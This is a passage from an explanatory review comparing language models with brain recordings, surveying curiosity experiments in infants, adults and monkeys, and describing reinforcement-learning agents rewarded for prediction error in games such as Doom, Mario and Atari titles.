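Representational similarity analysis tests whether items with similar hidden states in the network also produce similar activity patterns in the brain, without a fitted formula of this kind. Suppose a network's hidden states for "note" and "chord" are 0.2 apart, those for "chord" and "banana" 0.8, and those for "note" and "banana" 0.9. If the activity patterns in some brain region are 3, 7 and 8 units apart for the same pairs, the order is the same and the rank correlation is 1, even though the units differ. If the region's distances were 8, 7 and 3, the correlation would be −1.

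### Origins of the claim

Antonello and Huth trace the argument that brains and language models share an objective largely to Schrimpf and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that the better a language model was at predicting the next word, the better its hidden states predicted brain responses. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that next-word prediction is fundamental to how the brain processes language. In 2022, Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes on the surface of people's brains as they listened to a story, and found signs of an upcoming word up to two seconds before it began. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023), Caucheteux, Gramfort and King used fMRI recordings from 304 people listening to short stories to confirm that a linear formula can relate a model's activity to the brain's. Adding information about words further ahead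 improved the fit, and they concluded that the brain predicts over several timescales at once.

Brains and language models also process language in a similar order. HealthDay's *Study finds human language processing mirrors how AI understands words* (2026) describes recordings from people listening to a spoken story, in which later brain responses matched deeper layers of a language model. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) finds that this alignment in time emerges as models get larger, and that the predictability of the words alone does not explain it. In vision, the comparison of recurrent predictive learning with recordings from macaques was broadly similar, but used pictures instead of words.

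### Surprisal and the N400

A simpler comparison uses only the model's output. After "The pianist played the wrong", a model might give "note" a probability of 0.5 (a surprisal of 0.69 nats) and "banana" a probability of 0.0001 (9.21 nats). EEG shows a negative voltage, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after a person hears or reads a word, and it is larger for "banana" than for "note".

Kölbl, Tziridis and colleagues (2026), in *The predictive brain*, recorded EEG and MEG from 29 people listening to an audiobook. Three language models, BERT and two versions of Llama, were used to score how predictable each noun was. More predictable nouns produced a smaller N400 and were preceded by more brain activity. According to La Provincia's *El cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial predicen el lenguaje*, the audiobook was about 50 minutes of German science fiction, and the Llama scores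 fitted the recordings better than the BERT scores. This would make sense, since BERT learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, while a listener has heard only the words so far.

Kölbl and colleagues believe they are the first to show these effects with natural speech, but at least for the N400, *Tracking Naturalistic Linguistic Predictions with Deep Neural Language Models* (2019) had already reported a similar response at 400 milliseconds in people listening to a continuous narrative. In that study, surprisal from a neural network also predicted the EEG much better than a measure of how much each word differed from its context. This comparison matters because even a brain that had predicted nothing might find a strange word hard to fit into the sentence.

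Language models that predict text better can give worse estimates of human surprise, which one might not expect if brains simply shared the models' objective. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), surprisal from the Llama model with one billion weights fitted fMRI recordings from audiobook listeners better than surprisal from the one with three billion. A large model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so it may assign a fairly high probability to a rare name or technical phrase that the listener finds unpredictable.

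People's reports of surprise also seem to depend on longer stretches of text. Listeners may well be surprised by what a character does, but few are surprised by an "at" or a "the". UChicago News' *Mapping surprise in the human mind, with help from AI* describes an experiment in which Llama continued a story after each chunk, and researchers measured how far its continuation differed from the real one. The difference correlated with the surprise listeners reported and with patterns in their brain scans for chunks of 10 to 20 words, but not for single words.

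### Signs of a word before it begins

The N400 comes after the word, so it could reflect how easily the brain processes a word once it arrives. Goldstein's finding seemed to be more direct evidence of prediction, but the same result can appear without prediction when words often occur together. Suppose a voxel responds only to the word "Statue". In many texts "Liberty" comes two words later, so a formula that receives the numbers for "Liberty" can predict the voxel's response to "Statue". The brain would then seem to have represented "Liberty" in advance.

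*Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) describes how Schönmann and colleagues tested this explanation. In place of the brain, they used two systems that cannot predict. One represented each word by a fixed list of numbers, and the other represented only the sound of the speech. Both showed the same apparent signs of the next word before it began. Researchers had tried to remove such dependencies statistically, but Schönmann and colleagues found that the usual corrections fail.

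If the brain calls up "Liberty" in advance, its activity before the word should resemble its activity afterwards. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) disputes that the early activity represents the coming word. It found no stable overlap between the patterns before and after a word, and recordings with finer timing did not show long-range effects like those Caucheteux and colleagues reported.

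The early activity in the audiobook study may also have been a response to the preceding words, which differ between predictable and unpredictable nouns. These doubts remove what had looked like the most direct evidence that listeners predict, but they don't show that listeners fail to do so.

### Prediction at the boundaries of phrases

A language model's training loss includes its prediction at every token, but a 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* suggests that people predict more selectively. ESI's *paper on language comprehension* (2026), a summary from a Frankfurt neuroscience institute that took part, explains that listeners cannot hold every word in working memory, so the brain may group words into constituents, units such as "the wrong note" that combine into larger ones. The researchers therefore expected predictions to be more accurate within a constituent than across its boundary,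 and their experiments on brain activity and behaviour supported this.

Nai Ding, one of the researchers, said in IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* that the brain "sometimes sacrifices next word prediction" when a word starts a new sentence or major phrase. He thinks compressing the finished phrase into a single representation uses resources that would otherwise go to predicting the next word.

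Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, suggested to IBM that the effect may come from an older principle of closure, by which people are more open to what might follow once a phrase is complete. Words at phrase boundaries are often harder for a language model to predict too, so a useful test would compare words that a model predicts equally well, some inside a phrase and some at the start of one. If the brain predicts the words that start a phrase less well, the difficulty of the text cannot be the whole reason. Ding's account would then mean that the brain trades off accurate prediction against memory, whereas the standard next-token loss has no term for memory.

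### Learning a language in a scanner

All these studies concern people who already know the language. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied people as they learned a language and trained small networks on the same language with different training objectives, which comes closer to testing the objective.

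The 102 participants, all native speakers of Mandarin, spent seven days learning Brocanto2, an artificial language for describing the moves of a board game. It has 13 words, including "pleck" and "neep" for two of the game pieces. Adjectives and articles follow the noun and agree with it in gender, and the verb comes at the end. Nobody told the participants the rules. They heard a phrase or sentence, saw the corresponding piece or move, judged whether the phrase was grammatical, and then saw a tick or a cross as feedback. Each session had 288 such items, half of them with one deliberate mistake. The researchers scanned the participants on the first day and tested them on the seventh with 144 new items and no feedback.

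The networks were two-layer transformers with about 15 million weights each. The prediction model learned to predict the next token of grammatical sentences. The feedback model learned to classify sentences as grammatical or not, with the right answer as its target. Yang and colleagues treat this target as equivalent to the participants' feedback because, with only two possible answers, a cross also reveals the right one. The reward model learned the same classification task from a reward, using policy gradient. The researchers trained ten copies of each model from different random starting weights.

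| Model | Best performance in its own task | Copies with a significant match to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 91% of the sentences it produced were new and grammatical | 10 of 10 |
| Feedback | 100% of judgements correct | 4 of 10 |
| Reward | 98% of judgements correct | 0 of 10 |

To find these matches, Yang and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. For every small sphere of brain tissue, they measured how much the activity patterns differed between each pair of items, then tested how well the distances between items in all the models together explained these differences. They also included the distances in an untrained network, the lengths of the items and the blocks in which they had appeared. A model's unique variance is the part of the variation in brain activity differences that only that model explains.

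The prediction model had the largest share of it, although the participants were judging grammar and getting feedback on their judgements. It matched the brain significantly better than the other models in 8 of 12 large networks of brain regions. Its match extended to the nucleus accumbens, but fMRI does not measure dopamine, so this is little evidence of what dopamine was doing there. Different copies of the prediction model also gave nearly the same map of the brain, with an average correlation of about 0.86. For the feedback model, the average correlation was only 0.11 to 0.13, even though its copies had learned similar representations.

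As the prediction model trained, the changes in its representations first matched sensory and motor areas and later matched language and association areas. Every stage of the model was compared with the same scans from day one, when the participants' brains already showed both kinds of pattern, so this sequence does not show how people learn.

The results were different when Yang and colleagues tried to forecast participants' final scores on day seven. They built a separate model for each participant. Forecasts based only on the participant's early answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the final scores. Adding early brain activity from the regions that matched the feedback model raised the correlation to 0.43, so the variance explained rose from about 7% to 18%. Adding activity from the regions that matched the prediction model did not significantly improve the forecasts. The representations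 that learners share are therefore not necessarily the ones that distinguish good learners from poor ones.

This second result is less secure than the first. The direct comparison between the two kinds of brain information only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the regions came from a model whose match to the brain varied considerably between copies. When the researchers used a simpler statistical method on participants left out of the fitting, the two kinds did about equally well, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.27. However, the advantage of the feedback regions remained after several checks, including an adjustment for nonverbal intelligence.

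The reward model's failure shows that a network can master the task without representing the sentences as people do. Yang and colleagues say this does not rule out a role for reinforcement in language learning, since they tested only one algorithm. When they trained a network on reward and prediction together, the match to the brain returned.

Yang and colleagues also caution that Brocanto2 is a tiny language, and learning it may not resemble learning Spanish. The brain scans come only from the first day. The networks went through their material 200 times, much more often than the participants did. The objectives also required different training data, since the prediction model saw only grammatical sentences and no feedback. A version trained on twice as many grammatical sentences matched the brain just as well, which rules out the size of the training set as an explanation but not the difference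 in content. The paper therefore does not claim that prediction is necessary or sufficient for human learning.

### Shared objective or useful features

Features such as grammar and topic help a network predict the next word. A brain needs the same features to understand a story, whether or not it learned them by prediction. Antonello and Huth argue that these shared features are enough to explain the match between networks and brain recordings.

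Researchers collected 97 representations from language models, translation systems and simpler tools, and reproduced the earlier finding: how well a representation predicted the next word correlated at 0.847 with how well it predicted brain responses. They then measured how easily each representation could be converted into all the others, to estimate how general its information was. This measure also correlated strongly with the match to the brain, as did how easily a representation could be converted into one from an English-to-German translation system. The correlation with next-word prediction therefore doesn't establish that prediction is the brain's objective, since the same reasoning would make translation into German its objective too.

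Antonello and Huth also point to a difference between layers. The late layers of a language model are the best at predicting the next word, but the middle layers explained more of the brain's response in nearly every voxel. This is good evidence that the matching brain activity is not itself a guess at the next word, but weaker evidence about whether the brain learns by predicting. The middle layers of a language model also got their weights from the next-token loss, and a brain could likewise build general features by predicting and then use them for something else. Antonello and Huth accept that the brain may be doing predictive coding, but they argue that a match between language models and brain activity cannot show it.

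In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) suspect that the features behind the match between language models and brain activity are often much cruder. On a dataset they reanalysed, they could account for most of a trained model's score with sentence length, the sentence's position in the text, and a fixed list of numbers for each word, with pronouns replaced by the nouns they stood for. Word senses and sentence structure added only a little.

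A more recent experiment isolates sentence structure. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some of the other sentences used nearly the same words but swapped the roles, for example by having the director bring the equipment to the cameraman. Across all pairs of sentences, every model they highlight correlated positively with activity in the brain's language areas. But most pairs share few words, so a model can tell them apart without any grammar. For the 918 pairs that share most of their words, a model that ignores word order had a correlation of −0.204. Transformers averaged −0.045, and a model that explicitly labels who did what to whom reached 0.070.

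These numbers are small and hard to interpret. Fodor and colleagues also asked 502 people online to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, and for these pairs the ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data either. A transformer's failure to match the brain data is therefore weaker evidence against it. GPT-4 seems to register the difference between the director and the cameraman, since its ratings of the same pairs had a correlation of 0.838 with people's. The model that did best on the brain data also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. The gap between transformers and the brain data seems to come from how transformers combine the information into a representation of the whole sentence.

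Defenders of the comparison have answered some of these doubts. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations persist after dimensionality reduction and under new measures of similarity, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) separates a model's hidden states into more and less general features, and adds surprisal as a separate feature. It finds that the main, general features predict brain responses, rather than features peculiar to the model. Both results make it less likely that the match is a statistical accident, but neither favours a shared objective over shared features, since Antonello and Huth would also expect general features to match.

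Yang and colleagues tested the role of the training objective more directly, by varying the objective and keeping the architecture fixed. But their prediction model may have matched the brain because its features were richer. A network that predicts every token has to represent the whole sentence, while one that judges grammar needs only the information that affects its judgment. Another objective that required equally rich features might match the brain equally well. Prediction is still the best supported of the few objectives they tried.

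### Representation and motive

A match of this kind is evidence about how brains might learn. If people develop the same representations as a predictive learner, it is somewhat more plausible that they learned by predicting. The match is not evidence that people want to predict well, because they could use the same representations to seek out surprising sentences or to avoid them.

The people in these experiments, like the mouse in the frozen corridor, had almost no choices to make. Antonello and Huth's listeners only had to pay attention to the stories, and Yang and colleagues' participants worked through a fixed programme and were paid at the end. A participant who loved puzzles and one who was there for the money could have had equally good representations of Brocanto2.

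## Behavioural experiments: curiosity in people and animals

Psychologists have found that people and some animals seek out information that has no practical use to them, but it is harder to tell why they prefer one piece of information to another. A curious learner might look for large prediction errors, moderate ones, or errors that are getting smaller. These preferences can lead to quite different behaviour.

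### Early news about a drink

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two macaque monkeys choose whether to find out early how much water they would get. Two coloured targets appeared on a screen, and the monkey chose one by looking at it. The screen then showed a shape for a little over two seconds, after which the monkey got either a big or a small drink of water, with equal probability. The shape revealed which drink was coming if the monkey had chosen one colour, and was random if it had chosen the other. The choice did not affect how much water the monkey got. One monkey's drinks were 0.88 and 0.04 millilitres, so it got 0.46 millilitres on average with either colour.

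After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other nearly always. The researchers ran a second task to test whether the monkeys chose it because knowing early helped them prepare to drink, for instance by tensing their cheeks, and so enjoy the water more. Every trial now included a later shape that revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before the water came, so the monkeys could prepare whichever colour they chose. They still preferred to find out earlier. When the researchers swapped the colours' meanings, both monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so their preference was not simply for a particular colour.

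The researchers also recorded from 47 apparent dopamine neurons that responded to the water. These neurons tended to respond more strongly to the informative target than to the other one. The monkey with the stronger preference for information also had the stronger neural response to it, and the other monkey's neurons responded more strongly in sessions when it chose information more often. Standard temporal difference learning does not predict a difference in response between the targets, because both lead to the same amount of water and should have the same value. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka add that one popular version of the algorithm avoids advance information.

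### Curiosity or pleasant anticipation

A monkey could prefer the informative colour without caring about knowledge. If a shape that signals the big drink gives it 0.3 units of pleasure while it waits, and a shape that signals the small drink gives it 0.1 units of displeasure, the informative colour is worth 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 units more than the other, although both colours lead to the same amount of water on average. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka accept that their experiment cannot rule out explanations of this kind.

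*The value of what's to come* develops such an explanation into a model of choice, in which good news causes a prediction error that increases the pleasure of looking forward to the reward. The dopamine response to an informative cue would then reflect a more pleasant wait for the water.

Further experiments show how strong the preference is but do not settle its cause. According to *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, monkeys most preferred a target that always led to information, then one that did so half the time, then one that never did. Birds will give up some reward to get advance information. *To know or not to know*, a review of the animal experiments, reports that people and monkeys both want information more when they are more uncertain. Curiosity would explain this, but so could anticipation, if a bigger surprise makes the wait more pleasant.

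Curiosity is easier to distinguish from savouring when the news may be bad. An animal that only wants to savour a coming reward should avoid news that is likely to disappoint it, while a curious one should still want to know. People seem to have both motives. *The demand for and avoidance of information* proposes that people seek information about questions they like thinking about and avoid information about questions they don't. It treats curiosity as a separate reason to seek information. Experiments on curiosity alone therefore need questions whose answers are neither good nor bad news.

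### Paying and waiting for answers

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The wick in the candle of learning*, scanned people's brains as they read trivia questions and found that activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum, rose with their curiosity. The participants were 19 undergraduates who each read 40 questions, according to EMD Group's *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, a summary of the paper. Earlier studies had linked the caudate to anticipating reward, but activity there cannot show what the reward is.

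The researchers then ran a behavioural experiment in which participants could find out an answer by spending one of a limited supply of tokens or by waiting. Participants spent more tokens or time when they were more curious. This is better evidence of a motive than a rating, because a participant who only claimed to be curious would have had no reason to give up tokens or time.

What people give up for an answer may understate their curiosity. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* finds that the effort people expect an answer to take doesn't affect how curious they are about it. Someone who refuses to wait for an answer may therefore be as curious as someone who waits.

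People also remember answers better when they are curious about them. In *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit* (Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath, 2014), 19 people rated their curiosity about trivia questions and then had their brains scanned as they saw each question, waited 14 seconds and saw the answer. About an hour later, they recalled 70.6% of the answers they had been very curious about and 54.1% of the others. In a second experiment, 28 people tested after one day recalled 45.9% and 28.1%, respectively. Activity in the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens rose with curiosity when the question appeared, but not when the answer did.

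People may be more curious about subjects they already know something about, and this knowledge could also help them remember the answers. To avoid this problem, Gruber and colleagues showed an unrelated face while participants waited for each answer. Participants recognised the faces slightly better when they had been very curious about the question, scoring 42.4% after subtracting false alarms, compared with 38.2% when they had been less curious. A day later, the advantage held only for faces they recognised with confidence.

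This spill-over does not always occur. *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* finds that it depends on when the face appears, and *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* finds that curiosity worsens memory for unrelated school facts. The brain results do not hold for everyone either. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* found no difference in the nucleus accumbens or the hippocampus between learning with more and with less curiosity. There is stronger evidence that people remember answers better when they wanted to know them, but this is an effect of curiosity on learning. The experiments with tokens and waiting show that people will act to learn.

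Novelty seems to affect people's curiosity about a question even when their ignorance of the answer is the same, at least when they can compare it with newer questions. In *Does repetition enhance curiosity to learn trivia question answers* (2025), participants saw 60 questions, half of them twice, and got the answer to a repeated question only on the second showing. In both experiments, ratings of a question stayed the same when it was repeated. But when repeated and new questions appeared in a mixed order, participants were more curious about the new ones.

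### Three rules and three things to watch

A learner could use prediction error to choose what to watch, going wherever its error is largest, smallest, or falling fastest. Suppose it can watch a lamp that is always on, a series of coin tosses, or a light that flashes left or right in a hidden pattern with an exception one time in twenty.

The learner soon predicts the lamp without error. A fair coin causes an error of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the learner watches. The error for the pattern also starts at 0.69 nats, because at first the learner can only guess. Once the learner knows the pattern and allows for the exceptions, its average error falls to −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20 nats.

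| Source | Error at first | After one visit | After two | After three | After four | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pattern | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A learner that seeks error may try the pattern once, but its error there drops to 0.50, so the learner goes to the coin and stays. Researchers on artificial curiosity call this kind of trap the noisy-television problem. A learner that avoids error picks the lamp and learns nothing. A learner that seeks progress picks the pattern, where its error falls by 0.19 on the first visit, then by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. After that its error no longer falls anywhere, so it would move on if something new appeared.

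The learner has to sample each source before it can compare its progress across them. It also has to remember its earlier errors, because a single error of 0.69 could come from either the coin or a pattern the learner has not yet discovered.

### Infants and middling surprise

Infants can show that they have lost interest by looking away. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, a series of animations in which a box repeatedly opened to reveal either a toy or nothing. The probability that the toy appeared varied between animations, from 0 (after the first opening) to 1. Each animation ended when the infant looked away for one second.

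The researchers used a simple model to estimate how surprising each event was. The model starts with both outcomes equally likely and updates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs. If the toy has appeared ten times in a row, the model gives it a probability of 11/12 of appearing again. Its return then has a surprisal of 0.13 bits, and an empty box has a surprisal of 3.58 bits. (A bit is the surprisal of a coin toss, or 0.69 nats.) Infants were most likely to look away at events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 0.42.

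After controls for other influences, such as how long an animation had been running, the effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). It was much larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes, each holding a different toy.

Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting attention on events that are too simple or too complex to learn from. But the surprisal of an event does not show whether the infant can learn to predict it. Each toss of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, close to the infants' preferred level, so an infant who preferred moderate surprisal would watch the coin even though the tosses can't be predicted. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general preference for large or small errors, but it cannot distinguish a preference for moderate errors from a preference for progress in learning to predict.

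Changes with age and experience fit the learning-progress account somewhat better. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* notes that the maximum complexity infants prefer increases with age. In its own experiment, however, the number of edges in a scene affected looking times only in the older infants, not in the younger infants or toddlers. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes the idea that learners prefer sources slightly richer than what they have already learned. That idea would explain why the preferred level of complexity changes, whereas a fixed preference for 1.25 bits would not.

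### Choosing by progress

To test for progress directly, researchers have to follow a learner's errors over many choices. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, did this with 382 people in an online game about four families of monsters. On each of 250 turns, a participant chose a family, saw one of its monsters, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the second, they also differed in an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the last, the food was random and couldn't be learned.

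Everyone received one dollar regardless of their score. The researchers told 196 of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test at the end, and let the other 186 play however they liked. The free players spent 33% of their turns on the easiest family and 23% on the random one, where an even split would have been 25% each. Still, 52 of them mastered all three learnable families without being asked to. The participants preparing for a test spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other. Wanting to learn can evidently lead people to choose a random task, at least while they think it has a pattern.

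Ten and colleagues then asked what could predict each person's choices. In their model, the attraction of a family is

attraction = w₁ × success + w₂ × progress

Success is the share of correct guesses in the person's last 15 turns with that family, and progress is the change in this share from the earlier to the later part of those turns. If someone got 50% right in the earlier part and 80% in the later part, their progress is 0.3. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. A negative w₁ means the person prefers families in which they make more mistakes.

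The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either alone for 71% of the people preparing for a test and 74% of the free players. Choosing by progress also seemed to keep people away from the random family. Among those whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought mistakes.

However, the average normalised weight on progress was only slightly positive, at 0.08 for the free players and 0.06 for the others, with standard deviations of about 0.64 and 0.63. Many people must therefore have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave a family while they were improving at it. The experiment is good evidence that people track their progress, but weaker evidence that most of them pursue it.

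Progress is also hard to measure in the short run. With seven or eight guesses in each part, the success rate of someone guessing at random will typically rise or fall by about 25 percentage points between the two parts. A person who seeks progress could mistake a lucky streak in the random family for learning.

Two other experiments support a role for learning progress. Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments whose events followed noisy but learnable sequences. Participants were more likely to stay while making progress, and both expected progress and visual novelty influenced where they went next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found the same two influences in 102 four-year-olds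 who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. Children whose exploration was guided more by progress also learned better.

Researchers still disagree about how to calculate progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for counting the size of a change in performance regardless of its direction. Suppose the light in the earlier example starts to follow a new pattern, and the learner's error jumps from 0.20 to 0.60. If progress is the reduction in error, it is −0.40, which would drive the learner away just when there is something new to learn. Using the absolute change, 0.40, would attract the learner instead.

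Of the three rules, seeking progress fits people's choices best, but not well on its own. People who only sought error would have stayed with the random family, and people who only avoided it would have stayed with the easiest. People's choices depend on progress, novelty and a preference for easy or hard tasks, which varies between individuals and changes with their instructions. To seek progress, a learner has to compare its errors over time and choose what to practise, whereas a network can lower its loss on whatever text it is given without doing either.

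### The dark room

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, seems at first to imply the opposite of curiosity. It holds that all living things act and perceive in ways that minimise surprise. An organism cannot easily calculate its surprise, so in this theory it minimises free energy, a quantity that is never smaller:

free energy ≥ −ln p(s | m)

Here s is what the organism senses and m is its model of the world, so the right-hand side is the surprisal of its sensations. Perception lowers free energy by revising the organism's guess about the world, as in predictive coding, and action lowers it by changing what the organism senses.

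An organism that wanted only to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the organism expects, so an animal that expects a rich and stimulating environment will find a dark room surprising and leave. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* extends this argument to food and water by treating an inborn aversion to low blood sugar and dehydration as one of the organism's prior beliefs.

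Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.95 to being in the light with food nearby and 0.05 to being in the dark without food. An hour in the dark room then has a surprisal of −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats, and an hour in the light with food has a surprisal of 0.05 nats. The numbers would be reversed for a cave animal with the opposite expectations. Friston points out that such animals exist and do stay in the dark.

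This answers the objection as stated, but it builds a preference into the prediction. An ordinary prediction changes with the evidence, so after a month in the dark, a good predictor would expect more darkness. If it gave darkness a probability of 0.95, another hour there would have a surprisal of only 0.05 nats, and the animal would have no reason to leave. To keep looking for food, it must keep expecting food however often it is hungry. An expectation that the animal acts to fulfil, and keeps even when it proves wrong, functions as a preference.

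If the reward for an outcome is the logarithm of its expected probability, food has a reward of −0.05 and hunger −3.0, a difference of about 2.9. An animal that minimises its average surprisal under these fixed expectations will make the same choices as one that maximises this reward. Conversely, a softmax can turn any list of finite rewards into probabilities. Until someone specifies an organism's expectations, the claim that it minimises surprise is therefore little help in predicting what it will do.

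Thornton, as the information theorist, makes a similar point. He imagines four robot cameras at a football ground, all designed to reduce surprise but with different ways of assigning probabilities. One sees a patch of pink and crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen its outline. Another does nothing, because it assigns the highest probability to pictures made of blobs. A third moves away and stops in front of a tartan flag. The fourth, which understands football, recognises a pink elephant and flees. Thornton argues that the theory is true by definition if it allows any expectations, and that if it allows none, it predicts that agents will stay in a dark room.

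Friston responds that evolution limits the choice of expectations, since only some keep an animal alive in a given environment. He accepts that part of the principle is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which the fit survive and we know they were fit because they survived. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the debate, finds the framework valuable but doubts that every important feature of the human mind follows from it. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related worries, including whether such a general theory has any empirical content and whether it can explain exploration.

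Later work makes the preferences explicit. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* finds that an agent without preferences minimises free energy by understanding the causes of its sensations, while an agent with preferences also acts to bring about the sensations it prefers. According to the paper, the version with preferences, which also values information, solves the dark-room problem. It may well do so, but then the animal leaves the room because it prefers food and values information, not because of a general wish to avoid surprise.

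### Separating curiosity from ordinary reward-seeking

If information counts as a reward, any choice can be described as reward-seeking. A more useful question is whether people and animals want information only for the food, money or pleasant feelings that come with it. The monkeys got the same water whatever they chose, so they weren't choosing information to get more water. The pleasure of anticipating a reward could still explain curiosity, but the trivia experiments make this less likely, because people don't learn from the answer to a trivia question that a prize is coming.

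The test of value from research on goal-directed action could help here. If a monkey wants early news only because it looks forward to the water, it should lose interest in the news once it has drunk its fill. This alone would not rule out curiosity, because a monkey that is not thirsty may also stop wondering about water. But its interest in something unrelated to food or drink should remain, and if it gave up a little juice to satisfy that interest, thirst would be hard to accept as the explanation.

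Another test would be to let people play Ten's monster game for flat pay and then, without telling them, make the random family learnable and one of the learnable families random. People who wanted to be right would settle on whichever family they found easiest. People who liked mistakes would switch to the newly random family. People with a drive to learn should move to the newly learnable family when they notice that they are improving at it, even if moving carries a small penalty, and leave once they have mastered it.

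## Controlled experiments: systems rewarded for surprise or for accurate prediction

Psychologists have to infer what a child or a monkey finds rewarding, but engineers choose an artificial learner's reward. This lets engineers make the reward rise or fall with surprise and watch what the learner does. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tried both kinds of reward with agents that play video games. More recently, others have used reinforcement learning to reward language models for predicting text correctly. The game-playing agents' actions changed what they saw next, but the language models' predictions did not affect the text they were given.

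### A reward for wrong predictions

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the results of its own actions. One network turns each screen into a list of numbers, its features. A second network, the forward model, takes these features and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen. The intrinsic reward is

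r = (η/2) × (squared distance between predicted and actual features)

where η sets the size of the reward. If the forward model predicts (2, 1), the actual features are (1, 3) and η is 0.1, the reward is 0.05 × (1² + 2²) = 0.25.

The forward model is trained to minimize the same squared distance, so the reward for visiting a place shrinks as the model learns to predict it. The designers had to add the reward separately because the loss alone would not have made the agent explore.

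If the forward model had to predict pixels, leaves moving in a breeze would cause a large error at every step, and the agent might watch them forever. Pathak and colleagues want the features to cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another driver's car, but not the leaves. To get such features, they train a network to predict the agent's action from the screens before and after it. Information about the leaves doesn't help with this task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them. The same may be true of the other car, which is a weakness of the method.

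The agent played a version of the shooting game Doom, on a map where the game's only reward was one point for finding a vest. When the shortest route took about 270 steps, a standard reinforcement learner never found the vest. Learners given a bonus for prediction errors solved the task, whether the errors were in pixels or in features. With a route of 350 steps, only the feature-based bonus worked, and it gave a perfect score in 66% of runs, or two of the three done for each method.

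In another test, white noise filled 40% of the picture. The feature-based agent still got a perfect score on the 270-step task, while the pixel-based agent did much worse. Other agents received random numbers as the bonus, and none of them found the vest. The prediction errors must therefore have contained useful information about where to go.

In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no reward from the game but still got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge or kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this because an agent that dies early sees only a small, familiar part of the game. It never got past a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross, since its reward gave it no sign that there was anything on the other side.

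### Fifty-four environments

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the game's score nor a signal that a game had ended. The end signal can reveal the task. For example, in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that got a point for every moment it stayed alive would score well.

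Agents with features learned by Pathak's method outscored random button-pressing in 75% of the Atari games. Agents whose features came from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%, which surprised the researchers. One advantage of fixed weights is that they give the forward model a steady target. Using raw pixels as features worked poorly in every environment. An agent with random features discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel.

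These scores do not show that the agents were pursuing points. In Breakout, each broken brick makes the pattern on the screen less familiar, while losing the last life brings back the full wall that the agent has seen many times, so an agent that seeks unpredictable screens will also score points. When one agent controlled both sides in Pong, it learned to keep the ball in play longer and longer, which neither side would do if it were trying to win. The rallies eventually reached a limit of the game software, which started cycling through background colours.

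Burda and colleagues think that game designers arrange their games so that players who look for something new also make progress. In some games, though, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play.

### The noisy television

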